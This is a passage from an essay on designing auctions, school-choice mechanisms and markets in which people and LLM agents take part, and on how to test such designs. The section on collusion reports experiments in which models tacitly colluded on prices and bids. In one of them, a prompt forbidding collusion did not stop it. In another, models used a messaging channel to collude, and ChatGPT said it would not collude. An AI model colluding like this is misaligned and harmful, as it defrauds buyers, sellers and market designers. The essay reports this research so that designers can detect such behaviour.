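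In that version, the organiser asks students in turn whether a particular school is their favourite among those left. Amir has top priority at W and Y, so the organiser starts with Amir, who says no to W, then yes to Y, and gets it. Bella now has top priority everywhere and picks W. Carl has priority over Dina at X, prefers it to Z and accepts it, which leaves Z for Dina. Everyone gets the same school as before. A student who says yes gets the school immediately, and one who honestly says no is sure of a school at least as good as the one refused.

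The May draft of *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) reported that models played almost perfectly under this version. The September revision corrects that claim. The researchers had rebuilt each student's ranking from the answers and counted the pairs of schools in the wrong order. They found none, but a student who gets a school after one choice leaves no pair to check, and the program recorded this as an error of zero.

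A wrong answer can also go undetected. Suppose Amir wrongly says no to Y. Bella, whose favourite is also Y, truthfully says no to X and Z. The organiser then lets Amir choose from all four schools and he picks Y, so the record shows no mistake.

In September, Zhu and colleagues scored each decision separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku made 16 errors in 194 decisions (8.2%), mostly by turning down its favourite. Gemma 3 27B made 3 in 210, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash made none in 188 and 179 respectively. These rates can't show whether the sequential version reduced mistakes, because they count wrong answers to single questions, while errors in a full ranking are counted as wrongly ordered pairs.

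Evidence from people favours sequential choice. Cerrone and colleagues cite three experiments in which people were more truthful when they applied to one school at a time, even though these sequential versions of deferred acceptance weren't strategy-proof. Zhu and colleagues know of no earlier test of an obviously strategy-proof version with either people or models.

### What to add to the rules, and what to leave out

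Changing the format can be expensive, so Zhu and colleagues also tested adding short texts to the usual rules. For deferred acceptance, their *safety description* states that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate", and that a ranking sets the order in which schools consider a student, not whether they do. The auction version states that the bid determines whether a bidder wins, not what they pay. The table gives averages for the same four models.

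| Text added | Average bid minus value | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| Payoff tree | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| Safety description | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| Think one step ahead | – | 7.8% |
| Think two steps ahead | – | 5.1% |
| Consider what others will do | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| Consider what others expect you to do | −$3.47 | 9.1% |
| Be averse to risk | −$4.71 | About 18.8% |

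An error of 4.2% means that up to a quarter of the rankings may have been untruthful, because a ranking of four schools contains six pairs and the average ranking had 0.25 pairs in the wrong order. With the safety description, that limit falls to about one ranking in 80.

The safety description worked better for rankings than for bids. In the auctions, all four models' bids were closer to their values on average with either helpful text, but both improvements fell just short of statistical significance after Zhu and colleagues corrected for having tested twenty texts.

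A description that says truthful play is safe also has to be true of the mechanism. It would be false under the Boston mechanism, where students who rank schools honestly could get worse school places as a result.

Planning prompts hurt the weaker players most. When told to think one step ahead, Gemma 3 27B put 12.7% of pairs in the wrong order, up from 2.6%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such prompts give a model material for strategising without helping it see that strategising is pointless. The results for beliefs fit this explanation, since prompts to think about the other participants generally made play worse, even though the best action under both mechanisms doesn't depend on them.

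One prompt about beliefs did help, reducing the average distance between bid and value from $3.16 to $2.13. It told bidders that everyone was rational, that everyone knew this, and so on, then asked whether there was a strategy that all rational bidders would converge on. This wording pointed towards a single answer, whereas the other belief prompts invited a forecast.

If people react in the same way, telling them they are competing against AI could prompt them to think about their opponents and play worse, even in a strategy-proof mechanism. Nobody seems to have tested this. Until someone does, a designer who has to disclose that models are taking part could say in the same notice that participants' best action doesn't depend on who the others are.

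The last row of the table concerns instructions that a designer doesn't control. Zhu and colleagues told models to act like someone who would pay only $4 for an even chance of $10. Truthful play is a dominant strategy for cautious people too, so the instruction should have changed nothing, but it produced the largest errors in the table. Owners who tell their agents to be careful may therefore undo some of the benefit of a good description.

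### Menus for people and models

A *menu description* presents deferred acceptance from one student's point of view. For example, given the other students' rankings, Carl can get school X or Z but not W or Y. X and Z are his menu, and the mechanism gives him whichever he ranks higher. His own ranking can't change the menu, so he can only lose by misrepresenting which school he prefers.

In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) tested several descriptions of the mechanism on people. Many participants learned to work out who would get which place without realising that honesty was their best strategy. The menu description conveyed that honesty was best significantly better than the alternatives did. It changed behaviour little on average, but participants whose understanding passed a certain level ranked truthfully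 at very high rates. Some of them may have been more careful people who would have ranked truthfully anyway.

Direct advice has a clearer effect. Hermstrüwer (2019), in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, told some participants how the procedure worked, some what their best strategy was, and some both. Under deferred acceptance, both groups that learned their best strategy were more truthful.

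Menus may confuse models, at least in auctions. Zhu and colleagues described the second-price auction by telling each bidder that they face a "price to win", equal to the highest bid by anyone else, instead of stating the payment rule. The auction is the same, but the new description did not detectably improve the four older models' bids.

The four more capable models that Zhu and colleagues tested already bid almost exactly their value under the ordinary rules, so neither the payoff tree nor the safety description could help. The menu wording made two of them worse. Under it, Claude Sonnet 5, otherwise exactly truthful, missed its value by $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid as well as before.

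Claude Sonnet 5 had mistaken the auction for a first-price one. In 145 plans, mostly under the menu wording, it correctly derived the first-price equilibrium, which with three bidders is to bid two-thirds of one's value. For the average value of $24.50, that bid is about $8 too low. The menu wording omits the phrase "second-highest bid", which may normally lead the model to the right textbook answer. Wording also mattered in the clock auction, where Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out an average of $0.49 from its value under one description and $2.12 under another.

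These experiments show that a designer can't choose a description by testing it on people alone, or on a single model. The people ranked schools and the models bid in auctions, so the results don't establish that menus suit people but not models.

### Judging a description by what participants do

Reading the models' explanations to check a description would have been misleading in Zhu and colleagues' auctions. The four older models wrote a short plan before each bid, and the safety description improved their bids without improving their plans. None of the 600 plans written under that description repeated the point that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what the bidder pays. The payoff tree also barely changed the plans' references to the payment rule.

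Some prompts changed the models' explanations but not their bids. When the researchers asked models to consider the worst case for each bid, the share of plans that did so rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids showed no detectable improvement overall. In the clock auction, Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped out when the price was close to its value, whether or not it stated the rule for when to leave.

When a model's plan named an amount, its bid nearly always matched. But the plans are short and may leave out much of what produced the bid, so we can't tell from them whether a model understood the auction. Zhu and colleagues also didn't score the explanations models gave for their school rankings. A designer should therefore choose between descriptions by comparing the bids and rankings that follow them.

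### One rule, shown in different ways

The rising clock has the best evidence of helping both people and models, so it is the natural choice for a private-value auction that includes both. For rankings, separate experiments found that a safety description helped the older models and that advice about the best strategy helped people. The same instructions could easily include both texts, although nobody seems to have tested them together on both groups.

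A designer can also present the same rule differently to people and models. In a clock auction that hides when rivals leave, a sealed bid is equivalent to an instruction to leave at that price. People could watch the price rise while models that already bid truthfully submit sealed bids to the same auction. Unlike using separate rules, this gives nobody a reason to pose as a person or a machine, because every participant faces the same prices and has the same best action.

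## Testing a mechanism on a mixed population

Testing people and models separately can show that a format or description works for each group, but not that it works when both take part. Before paying for sessions with people, a designer can quickly screen candidate formats with models alone. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, collected 176,000 pricing decisions from four models in under six hours. The best candidates then go through the steps below, which lead to a test with people and models together.

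### 1. Define the participant

A participant may be a person, a model with its developer's default instructions, or a model that a person has instructed. A person may also keep control and take a model's advice. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes AI advisors, coaches and delegates in negotiation, of which only delegates make the offers themselves.

The person instructing a delegate matters a great deal. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that would negotiate the sale of a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide if they made a deal and gained nothing otherwise. Each person wrote one prompt for the buyer and one for the seller, could test both in simulated negotiations, and earned a bonus that rose with their agents' gains.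 Other participants negotiated the same sale themselves.

Results varied at least as much between agents as between people, even though everyone had the same goal and the agents knew nothing about their authors' characteristics. The content of the prompts explained about 63% of the variation and the authors' measured traits about 17%, while better models made little difference. According to Bronevetsky's *Agentic Interactions* (2026), notes on a talk by Imas, human pairs most often split the gain equally, and the gap between men and women reversed when agents negotiated.

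A test therefore needs prompts from many users. Suppose 70% of the variance in an agent's result comes from who wrote its prompt and 30% from chance in each run. If the designer divides 1,000 runs evenly among five prompts, the variance of the average is 0.7/5 + 0.3/1,000, about 0.14 times the variance of a single result. With 100 prompts, it is about 0.007 times. If the designer wrote the only prompt, it could not fall below 0.70 times, no matter how many runs were added.

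Some platforms may collect instructions in other ways. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, and agents then traded their belongings for them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, each person in two of the four parallel markets had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Here the model did matter. Practical Ecommerce reports that Opus agents earned $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase. Perhaps an interview depends less on the user's skill than a written prompt does, or perhaps these two models differed more than those in the car experiment. A designer can avoid the question by testing the method of instruction the real platform will use. If users can choose whether to delegate, the test should give them that choice too, because those who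 delegate may differ from those who don't.

### 2. Choose the models and their shares

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) found that a mixed market doesn't behave like an average of one-model markets, so testing each model against copies of itself isn't enough. They repeated a 2008 experiment in which six traders forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. Each period's price was the average forecast plus 3, all divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the asset's true value, the price is 60. Higher forecasts raise the price, so optimistic forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, and five of the six original human markets formed bubbles.

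Of the 15 models that Saxena and colleagues tested, 14 behaved consistently when they traded only with copies of themselves. Copies of Qwen3-14B formed a bubble every time, for example, and copies of Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60. When the researchers combined six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, bubbles appeared in 26 of 50 runs. In six of those 26 runs, the first 25 periods were fairly calm.

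The price rose well above 660, so the steady models must have changed their behaviour. Forecasts could not exceed 1,000, and the price could never have passed 660 if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60. In another test, Saxena and colleagues put each of these two models in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both stopped forecasting the true value and began to follow the trend. In explaining its forecasts, Gemini 3 Flash predicted what the others would forecast. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen copies, and made the bubbles rise and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously, earned 320 points per period, and slowed the rise.

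These markets contained no people, and only one combination of models gave unpredictable outcomes; the markets with five Qwen copies always formed bubbles. Still, they show that how a model plays with its own copies does not always predict how it plays with others. A designer should run sessions with people only, with models only, with the expected share of models, and with the highest plausible share. Some sessions should include models from several suppliers.

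Each combination also needs many runs. When bubbles form in 52% of sessions, a designer who runs three sessions has a one-in-four chance of seeing the same outcome in all three and might conclude that the market is predictable.

### 3. Vary the description and the opponent separately

A crossed design like Ferraz and Houf's separates the effect of what people read from the effect of whom they face. The designer needs to run sessions with and without models, and show the planned notice in some of each. The notice can be truthful in both kinds of session if it says that models may take part, and a lottery then decides whether they do. The response effect that matters for the platform is the difference between people who read the notice and face models and people who do neither.

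Sessions should run in random order over the same period. If each person meets several kinds of opponent, the order should vary between people. Otherwise the effect of practice can look like a reaction to models, as it may have in Barak and Costa-Gomes's guessing experiment.

Models in the guessing game chose lower numbers when the prompt described cleverer opponents, so a bidding agent may bid differently depending on whether its prompt mentions people, other agents or neither. Agents in the test should get the same information they will get on the platform.

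### 4. Measure direction, spread and correlation

An average can hide large differences. For example, GPT-4o underbid by about as much as people overbid. The designer should also record the direction and spread of errors, and how correlated they are across participants.

Copies of one model are not independent draws, so the formula for correlated errors in the first section applies to them, with ρ as the correlation between any two copies' actions. If each action has variance σ², the average of 100 independent actions has variance 0.01σ². With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.505σ², so 100 copies average out errors about as well as two independent participants. Adding more copies barely helps, because the variance can't fall below ρσ². Adding a model from a second supplier helps more if the two models' errors are unrelated. With 50 copies of each model and the same correlation of 0.5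 within each, the variance falls to 0.255σ².

In an extreme case of this uniformity, Lee found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose an opening price of 3.00 all 220 times and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose 2.50 all 220 times. One copy of each model would have shown the same opening price as all 220.

Correlated errors can change the average price in an auction as well as how much the price varies. Suppose ten bidders in a second-price auction all value an object at $20, and each bids $2 too much or $2 too little with equal probability. If their errors are independent, at least two of them bid $22 in 99% of auctions, so the price is $22. If the bidders are copies of one model and all make the same error, the price is $22 half the time and $18 the other half. The average bid is $20 in both cases, but the correlation lowers the seller's average revenue from $21.96 to $20 and makes the revenue from any one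 auction much harder to predict.

A single round can't reveal whether participants' errors are correlated, because a shared error looks like a shift in the average. The designer has to repeat the task with different values or histories and check whether the errors rise and fall together. Saxena and colleagues split the average squared error of individual forecasts into the squared error of the group's average forecast, which is the common part, and the spread around that average. If two traders forecast 70 and 80 and the price turns out to be 60, the average squared error is 250, of which 225 is common and 25 is spread.

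In the market with six different models, 41% of the squared error was common. The share would be about 17% for six unbiased forecasters with independent errors. The models came from five developers but received the same prices, which may be enough to make their errors similar. Using models from several developers therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

### 5. Decide in advance which results would change the design

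Designers who have already chosen a format can find reasons to dismiss a bad result, so before the test they should write down which results would lead to which changes. In the earlier trading example, the designer could commit to replacing the double auction with the posted price if the double auction's average gains in mixed sessions were clearly below the posted price's 0.125.

The example also shows that confirming a small advantage takes a much larger test than detecting a serious failure. If everyone plays the equilibrium, the double auction yields 0.141 on average, but gains from single trades have a standard deviation of 0.24, so the advantage over 0.125 reaches two standard errors only after about 970 trades. If the seller is the model that asks too much, the average falls to 0.066, and about 50 trades are enough to detect the shortfall.

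These numbers apply only if trades are independent. When the same participants meet repeatedly, the designer should count sessions rather than trades. Lee treats each 200-round market as one observation because results from different parts of a market were closely related.

### 6. Repeat the test when models change

Lee expects the ranking of models in the pricing experiment not to last, because the models on offer change every few months. A designer can repeat a small, fixed set of runs whenever a supplier updates a model, the default instructions change, or the share of models in the population leaves the tested range. People's reactions may also change as they gain experience with models, so some repeat runs should include people.

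A repeated experiment needs enough runs to distinguish a real change from chance. Lee ran every combination of models ten times on each of two consecutive days. With two Gemini and two GPT sellers, profits rose above the competitive level by 5% of the possible gain on the first day and by 65% on the second. Chance would produce a gap this large in at least one of the eleven combinations about one time in nine. But Lee can't rule out that a supplier changed a model overnight.

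### Checking for collusion

Sellers collude when they jointly keep prices above the competitive level. They can do this without an agreement if each avoids cutting its price because the others would cut theirs in response. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether models collude without being asked to. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for its next round, but the two could not communicate. The prompt was to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

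The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist selling both products would have charged 1.92. Prices settled above the competitive level under both of the main prompts. With the prompt that included a reminder that profit was the goal, prices were sometimes above even the monopoly price, and profits were close to a monopolist's. With the prompt that included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales volume, prices averaged 1.69. In February 2026, after two years of progress in language models, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, still above the competitive level.

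Fish and colleagues also identified part of the cause. They returned the market to an earlier round, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the round again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. When the sentence was instead about undercutting the competitor, prices fell by about as much. The replacement also erased some of the model's other notes, but that can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects.

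Lee extended the experiment to four sellers in September 2026, using the cheapest model from each of four suppliers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In the table, 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

| Sellers | Average price | Share of possible gain from collusion | Markets with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
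| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

Averaging the one-model markets would again have given poor forecasts. The four one-model markets average 40%, but the market with one of each model reached only 2%. Mixtures with Gemini tended to be more collusive than their parts, probably because Gemini opened at the highest price and prices stopped changing before they had fallen far. After Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures, only the drop in the four-model market remains significant, and only on one of two tests, so the explanation for the Gemini mixtures is tentative.

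Profits can also be a misleading sign of which sellers are keeping prices high. When two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers competed, the Gemini sellers kept prices high, but the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and earned more.

Telling models not to collude may not stop them. Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, while outside enforcement did.

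Models can also collude as bidders. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 bid repeatedly in first-price auctions for an object worth the same to both. When the prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder earned 11.5% of the object's value on average, and the seller received about 77%. When the reminder was instead that higher bids win more often, each bidder earned 0.6%.

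A strategy-proof rule doesn't solve the problem, because it only ensures that no bidder can gain by changing their own bid alone. Suppose Ann values an object at $20 and Ben values it at $15. If both bid truthfully in a second-price auction, Ann pays $15. If Ben bids zero, Ann pays nothing, and Ben is no worse off because he would have lost anyway. Ann can do the same for Ben in the next auction. Ben can't profit by outbidding Ann, because he would pay $20 for something worth $15 to him. This collusion is harder to sustain in a first-price auction, which isn't strategy-proof, because Ann would have to bid low to benefit and Ben could then outbid her cheaply.

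To detect collusion, the designer should keep the same participants together for many rounds and compare prices with both the competitive and the monopoly level. The test should include any messaging channel that the platform will offer, because models used such channels to collude in an Andon Labs experiment cited by Fish and colleagues. A reserve price limits the seller's loss from collusion. With a reserve of $12, Ann would pay at least $12, and the seller would lose at most $3 instead of $15.

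### What simulated participants can replace

Models can help rank candidate formats for people. Shah and colleagues' results suggest using models that can follow the rules but can't solve the auction. Tests with only models can also expose confusing instructions and give early warning of collusion.

Simulations that use models in place of people can't measure the response effect, because they show only how models react to other models. Henning and Camerer (2025) cite evidence in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science* that people dislike bargaining with AI. A designer could tell a model to imitate someone with this dislike, but the prompt would have to specify how strong the dislike is, which is what the designer needs to find out.

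Some models resemble people in particular markets. In Saxena and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-14B's bubbles were closer to human ones in size and frequency than standard theory predicted. But its prices took 6.6 periods to peak and 8.6 to fall by half, while prices in human markets took 15.6 and 3.2. Measuring this resemblance also required human data, and the people in that data had never traded with a model. Once a designer has run mixed sessions, simulated people that reproduce the results could help explore small variations on the design.

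### How a test can mislead

A model may already know the game. Saxena and colleagues gave each model only the instructions and asked it to identify the experiment. Four of the 15 models could, including o3 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes cited the price equation, which isn't in the instructions. No model knew how high the human bubbles had risen, and the researchers conclude that memory did not drive their main results. Qian and colleagues reduced this risk by inventing a new trading game.

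Designers can't easily tell from reading a prompt which words will matter. Fish and colleagues added an instruction to value early profits more than later ones, which in theory should weaken collusion. The average price stayed at 1.69, and the models mentioned price wars more often in their notes. A designer should therefore test several wordings of each prompt and report the range of results. Asking the model how it will behave can't replace these tests. ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller to collude.

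Faulty software can make models look more different than they are. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, an initial analysis suggested that two models differed widely in how often they reached agreement. After the researchers corrected for a program that had misread some replies, the rates were about 97% and 93%.

| Problem | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The model has memorised the game | It can identify the experiment from the instructions, or plays differently when only the story changes |
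| The result depends on the prompt's wording | Rewording the prompt changes the result more than repeating the run does |
| The model is outdated | The current version's results on the same runs fall outside the old range |
| Software misreads replies | Recorded actions don't match a sample of replies that someone has read by hand |
| The average combines different outcomes | Few sessions end near the average |
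| The session is too short | Prices or bids are still changing at the end |
| Low profits look like competition | Prices are above the monopoly level |
| Practice looks like a reaction to models | The result depends on which opponent came first |
| People don't believe the notice | Their guesses about whom they faced contradict what they read |
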